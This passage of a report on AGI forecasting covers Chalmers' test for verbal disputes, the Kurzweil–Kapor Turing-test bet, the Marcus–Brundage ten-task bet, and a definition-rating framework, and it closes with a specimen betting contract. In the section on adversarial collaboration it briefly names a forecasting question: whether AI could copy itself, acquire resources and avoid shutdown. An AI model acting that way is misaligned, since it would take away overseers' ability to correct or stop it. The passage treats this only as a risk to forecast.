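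Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about whether progress will speed up. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. *TasteVal* shows how much such a belief can affect a forecast. It tested how well AI systems choose which experiments to run and found that, by its measure, this skill had doubled every three months since December 2025. Substituting that trend into the AI Futures Model moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, without changing the definition of "superintelligence". However, the tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, unlike much real research, and the paper calls the substitution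 naive.

People also disagree about whether today's methods are enough to reach AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of the researchers thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were sufficient and 26% thought they might be. Some may have had a more demanding definition of AGI in mind than the poll's, but the Millennium Prize question shows that experts can be just as divided when the milestone is clear. If mathematicians confirm OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the experts who answered 30% will have learned something about AI that they couldn't have learned by agreeing on what "AGI" means.

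## How can opponents agree on terms in advance?

Two opponents who want to bet on AGI should first find out whether they disagree about AI or only about the word. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for this in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), which begins with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Nobody disputes where the man or the squirrel went, so once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

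Chalmers calls his test the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the banned words that the two people still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If they find one, at least some of their dispute is about the world. If they can't, it is probably verbal.

Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if agreeing that it's true, or that it's false, would lead two reasonable people to agree on the original question too. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet usually agree about its size and orbit, so banning the word "planet" leaves them with little to discuss.

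### A believer and a sceptic without the word

Eddy Keming Chen, who co-wrote the *Nature* Comment, can play the believer, and Gary Marcus can play the sceptic. In the description of a public lecture, *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chen claims that the problem of creating AGI "has been solved" by reasonable standards, including Turing's. He thinks experts deny this for partly conceptual, partly emotional and partly commercial reasons. The answers below are guesses based on both men's published arguments, and they avoid the banned terms "AGI", "general intelligence" and "human-level".

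| Sentence | Chen | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| The best models do well on olympiad mathematics | Agrees | Probably agrees |
| Models don't set their own goals | Agrees | Probably agrees |
| The best models cope with unfamiliar problems about as well as an educated adult | Probably agrees | Disagrees |

The last sentence is the only one they can argue about. If Marcus accepted it, he would lose much of his case against AGI, but Chen might reject it without changing his mind, because he allows a general intelligence to make some odd mistakes. So they seem to disagree partly about AI and partly about what the word means, which Chalmers calls a partly verbal dispute.

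Chen and Marcus might also disagree about what "cope" and "unfamiliar" mean, so they should ban those words too and try again. They might arrive at a claim they could bet on immediately, such as "When doctors change one important detail in each of 100 medical cases, the model gets at least as many right as the median doctor."

Chalmers also has a version of this method for disputes about what something is. AGI₁ could mean strong performance across many kinds of mental task, and AGI₂ could mean competence that carries over reliably to new situations. Marcus might concede that AGI₁ exists, and Chen might concede that AGI₂ doesn't. They could still disagree about whether a system with only AGI₁ can do an office job unsupervised, which matters more to an employer than which of the two is called AGI.

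The method can fail if the banned word expresses an idea so basic that no other words can replace it. A sceptic might insist that models don't "understand" anything, yet be unable to name any difference this makes to the models' behaviour or inner workings. That could be a verbal dispute, or the sceptic might have run out of words, since failing to find a suitable sentence in an afternoon doesn't prove that none exists. Chalmers thinks such exceptions are rare. But *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that, in philosophy at least, anyone who calls a debate merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof, because they are accusing careful people of arguing about nothing.

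The method can also expose false agreement. Sofia and Kenji, who both predicted AGI in 2040, would discover that they disagree once they had to say what they expected to happen that year.

Opponents need to do this exercise before they sign anything. Chalmers points out that a word's meaning matters once a contract depends on it. He cites the Monty Python sketch in which a customer pays for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether he got what he paid for depends on what "argument" means.

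### A bet on the Turing test

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. They set the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil 2002, *Bet 1*). The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

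Opponents put most of their effort into choosing the judges. According to *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on a three-person committee or send someone in their place. Those two choose a third member with a "middle ground" position, and the Long Now Foundation chooses if they can't agree. If Kurzweil or Kapor is no longer available, the foundation appoints a person who shares his views, so the bet can continue after both men die. The committee then picks three judges and three human participants whom the judges don't know, so neither man can choose the judges alone.

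Each judge chats by text with the computer and the three humans for two hours each. The computer has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must take it for a human.
- The judges rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the humans.

Suppose a computer imitates people perfectly, so that the judges rank the candidates at random and each names the lowest-ranked one as the machine. Across all possible rankings, the computer's chance of passing both tests is 36 in 64, or about 56%. The rules require at least three such trials per session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. If the trials are independent, its chance of passing the session depends heavily on that number.

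| Trials out of three that the computer must pass | A perfect imitator's chance |
|---|---|
| At least one | 92% |
| At least two | 59% |
| All three | 18% |

The committee can fill this gap, but its members will then know how good the computers are and which answer helps whom.

Kurzweil can also call for sessions before 2029 if he raises the money, though the foundation needn't run more than two. Every extra session gives him another chance to win. But the rules provide for a final session in 2029, which avoids a problem with the Metaculus questions, where nobody has to run the tests.

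The definition of "Human" is now outdated. It excludes anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, even through an external computer, so read literally, it could disqualify any judge who uses a chatbot at work. But Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change a rule that turns out to be unfair or impossible to apply. If either of them is no longer available, the committee can change it.

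Nobody seems to have held a session for this bet yet. When people declared in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil declined to claim victory (Business Insider, *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet*, 2014). Rao's *AI has passed the Turing test* (2026) reports that two language models have now convinced people they were human, but not under the bet's rules.

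Those rules may be easier to satisfy than they look, because they don't require judges to know how AI fails. Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* quotes the philosopher Peter Millican as saying that deceiving people has turned out to be much easier than anyone expected. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to Metaculus forecasters. In October 2025, they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, but only even odds that an AI would pass a test with expert judges by May 2029.

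### A bet on ten tasks

Marcus made his bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* lists ten tasks taken from two of Marcus's essays. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

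At those odds, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if his chance $p$ of winning satisfies

$$2{,}000\,p > 20{,}000\,(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ has to be above 91%. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a much lower figure in January 2025, when 54 forecasters gave him 17%.

The panel hasn't announced a verdict on any of the tasks, so the table is a provisional reading of the evidence in October 2026. "Disputed" means the two sides could reasonably read the existing evidence differently. "Unmeasured" means nobody seems to have published a test that matches the task's wording.

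| Task | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Disputed | GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are far simpler than most commercial ones |
| Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | Disputed | Astra helped to do this for the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, but "arbitrary" covers much more |
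| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help | Disputed | The same proof might count, if it holds up |
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Unmeasured | No agreed test |
| Answer questions about a new novel reliably | Unmeasured | No pass mark for "reliably" |
| Write short biographies without inventing facts | Unmeasured | No agreed sample or error rate |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unmeasured | No agreed sample or error rate |
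| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unmeasured | Benchmarks set different tasks |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | Unmeasured | Depends on the judges' taste |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | Unmeasured | Depends on the judges' taste |

None of the ten tasks has clearly been met, although Marcus himself thought in September that Astra might manage one or two. To win, Brundage needs at least one of the discovery, the book and the screenplay, because the other seven tasks are not enough. Those three require work that hardly any human could do, so Brundage could lose the bet even if a system matched most professionals at most office work.

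The wording also uses the plural "AI systems". If eight separate systems each did one task, Brundage could claim he had won, and Marcus could reply that he meant a single general system. They could have prevented that argument by adding the word "one".

### What opponents still disputed after talking

In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents work together to find out why they disagree, which a bet doesn't explain. The Forecasting Research Institute's debate on AI risk, mentioned earlier, is an example. Its 22 participants shared a definition of existential catastrophe, which settled much of the dispute over wording, yet weeks of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. They agreed more about the next thousand years than about the period up to 2100, which suggests that much of their dispute was about how soon AI would become dangerous. One of the most useful questions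 they found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. In November 2025, some of its writers published a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the next few years. They still disagreed about whether it was likely to arrive that soon. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect superintelligence soon, but before the statement a reader could easily have thought that they expected it to be ordinary.

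### Should people fix the word, replace it or drop it?

The most obvious remedy is for everyone to negotiate and use a single definition. Forecasters could compare their dates directly, and nobody could quote the HLMI date as if it were the only one. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones adds that small countries could use a shared standard without paying to develop their own, but worries about who would write it. Governments that adopt a definition from an AI company may also adopt a threshold that suits the company. Aguilera Briones therefore wants them to be able to challenge the definition, check for themselves whether a system meets it, and refuse later changes. Negotiators could also agree too easily by choosing a word like "most" that each reads differently.

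Researchers could instead publish a profile of scores without a verdict, which would spare them from choosing weights. Ruth could look at the range of tasks and Omar at learning, and neither would have to accept the other's priorities. But a contract or a bet needs a yes-or-no answer. Journalists also tend to want one number, so somebody will average the scores even if the researchers don't.

Opponents can agree on dated milestones and judge each one yes or no, without needing one overall verdict. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu used this method to bet that AI progress would be fairly slow. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if no more than one milestone on a list was reached by the end of 2025. The list included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, over 80% on the APPS programming benchmark and a robot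 that could wash dishes and put them away without breaking any. With a list, missing one milestone matters little, and people can see which kinds of progress came early. But developers can train specifically for a listed benchmark, and an unlisted ability may matter more than any on the list.

Others want to drop the term, at least as a goal. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that treating AGI as the field's guiding aim creates an illusion of consensus and hides choices about what AI is for. They would prefer several specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. On this view, disagreement about AGI is useful because it shows that people want different futures. The main objection is that companies, investors and governments will keep using the word regardless, and if critics stop discussing what it means, the people with the most to gain will define it without them.

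Bettors can drop the term "AGI" more easily than society can. In August 2026, five people agreed to the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up $60,000, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak. At 4:1 odds, the bet is worth taking for them if they think the chance of this is above 20%. Growth is measured from the peak so that a recovery from a depression doesn't count as an AI boom. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 and then recovered to 100, it would have grown by nearly 18%.

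The title mentions AI, but the condition mentions neither AI nor AGI, so government statisticians can settle the bet without an opinion on either. The result is also weaker evidence of what AI can do, because very capable systems might raise growth by only 5% a year if regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of electricity held them back. Betting on growth therefore suits people who want to know about economic growth, but finding out what AI can do requires testing its abilities.

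### Checking a definition before relying on it

Anyone who keeps the word still has to choose a definition. In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed a framework called DAF-AGI for judging whether a definition can settle public claims. It works like this:

1. Write down the definition and identify what it counts as an achievement, such as test scores, paid work or efficient learning.
2. Rate it as low, partial or high on five criteria. These are whether people can test it, whether it requires breadth, whether it states the role of autonomy, whether it names a clear comparator, and whether its meaning stays stable over time.
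3. Give a written reason for each rating, and don't add the ratings up.
4. Record who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who decides whether a system qualifies, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can change the rules.
5. Take a claim that AGI has arrived and see which definitions support it and what it leaves unspecified.

Aguilera Briones applied the ratings to four published definitions and to a common informal one, that AGI outperforms people on most mental tasks.

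| Definition | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparator | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal: outperforms people on most mental tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's definition, with ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

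The Charter gets only "partial" for autonomy because it requires "highly autonomous" systems without explaining how to check for autonomy. A definition that explicitly made autonomy optional would score higher. This is sensible because judges need a stated rule to apply, whether or not they agree with it.

Some of the ratings look generous. Chollet's formula is rated "high" for testability, but it relies on quantities that nobody can calculate exactly. The rating fits the ARC-AGI benchmark instead, and even the people who run that benchmark say that passing it isn't enough for AGI. The ratings also depend on what the definition is for. Aguilera Briones designed them for public verdicts and accepts that a definition meant to trigger safety precautions could tolerate more false alarms.

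In the only trial so far, described earlier, the claim that current systems are AGI passed under some definitions and failed under others. Aguilera Briones concluded that nobody can settle the claim until its supporters specify a definition, a comparator, a set of tasks and a way of certifying success. The verdicts still diverged when the definitions were regrouped into those that reward results and those that reward underlying capacities, but this is a weak check because the same person designed both groupings.

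No independent raters have tried the framework. Two people could test it by separately rating the 25 cells of the table. If both assigned ratings at random in the proportions shown above (13 partial, 8 high and 4 low), they would agree on about 40% of the cells. Agreement on 60% would therefore be only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

### A specimen agreement

The agreement below is a hypothetical example written for this report. Ruth bets that AI will be able to do ordinary desk work by the end of 2030, and Omar bets that it won't.

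1. *Claim.* Ruth wins if one AI system passes the test below by 31 December 2030. Otherwise Omar wins, unless clause 10 or 11 applies. The loser gives $1,000 to a charity of the winner's choice.
2. *System version.* Ruth names one system by its exact version number before the test. Customers must already be able to buy it, and the developer may not change it until the test is over.
3. *Tasks.* The judges collect 200 unpublished tasks from employers, 20 from each of ten desk occupations that Ruth and Omar list today. Each task took a professional between an hour and a week. A quarter of the tasks depend on information given in earlier ones.
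4. *Comparator.* The system competes with the professionals who originally did the tasks, all of whom had at least three years' experience.
5. *Reliability.* The system gets one attempt at each task. Graders from the same occupation, who don't know who did the work, decide whether the employer could use it without corrections. The system passes if they accept at least as large a share of its work as of the professionals' work, and if its share isn't more than 30 percentage points lower in any occupation.
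6. *Cost.* Running the system on all the tasks must cost no more than the employers paid the professionals.
7. *Harness.* The system may use memory features and tools that its developer offers to all customers and didn't build for this test. It gets the same files and internet access as the professionals had, and no human help.
8. *Judges.* Ruth and Omar appoint one judge each, and those two appoint a third. If they can't agree within 30 days, they draw a name from a list that Ruth and Omar attach today. No judge may work for an AI company or own shares in one. Anyone who leaves is replaced in the same way.
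9. *Voting rule.* Two votes out of three decide. The judges vote on each clause separately and publish their reasons. They don't vote on whether the system is AGI.
10. *Borderline cases.* If the two acceptance rates are within 5 percentage points of each other, the judges repeat the test with 200 new tasks and count all 400. If the rates are then within 2 points, or if a majority of the judges find that a clause has two equally reasonable readings with opposite results, nobody pays.
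11. *Running the test.* Ruth may ask for one early test, and the judges hold a final one in December 2030. Ruth and Omar put money aside for both in advance. If the judges can't hold the final test, nobody pays.

Omar would insist on the last sentence of clause 3 because he cares about learning after training, and a system that forgets each task would lose marks there. Clause 10 treats close scores as a near tie. If graders would accept 85% of the work from both the system and the professionals in the long run, luck alone would put their scores more than 5 percentage points apart in about 14% of 200-task tests and about half of 50-task tests.

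The agreement's weakness is its cost. Grading 400 pieces of work at half an hour each and $50 an hour costs $10,000, ten times what either bettor has staked. Two friends would do better with a few milestones that are cheap to check, while a forecasting institute or the people behind the growth bet could afford the full test.

The agreement also leaves out physical work. Jonas, who thinks a system isn't AGI until it can do plumbing, could still take either side, because nobody who signs has to call the winning system AGI.
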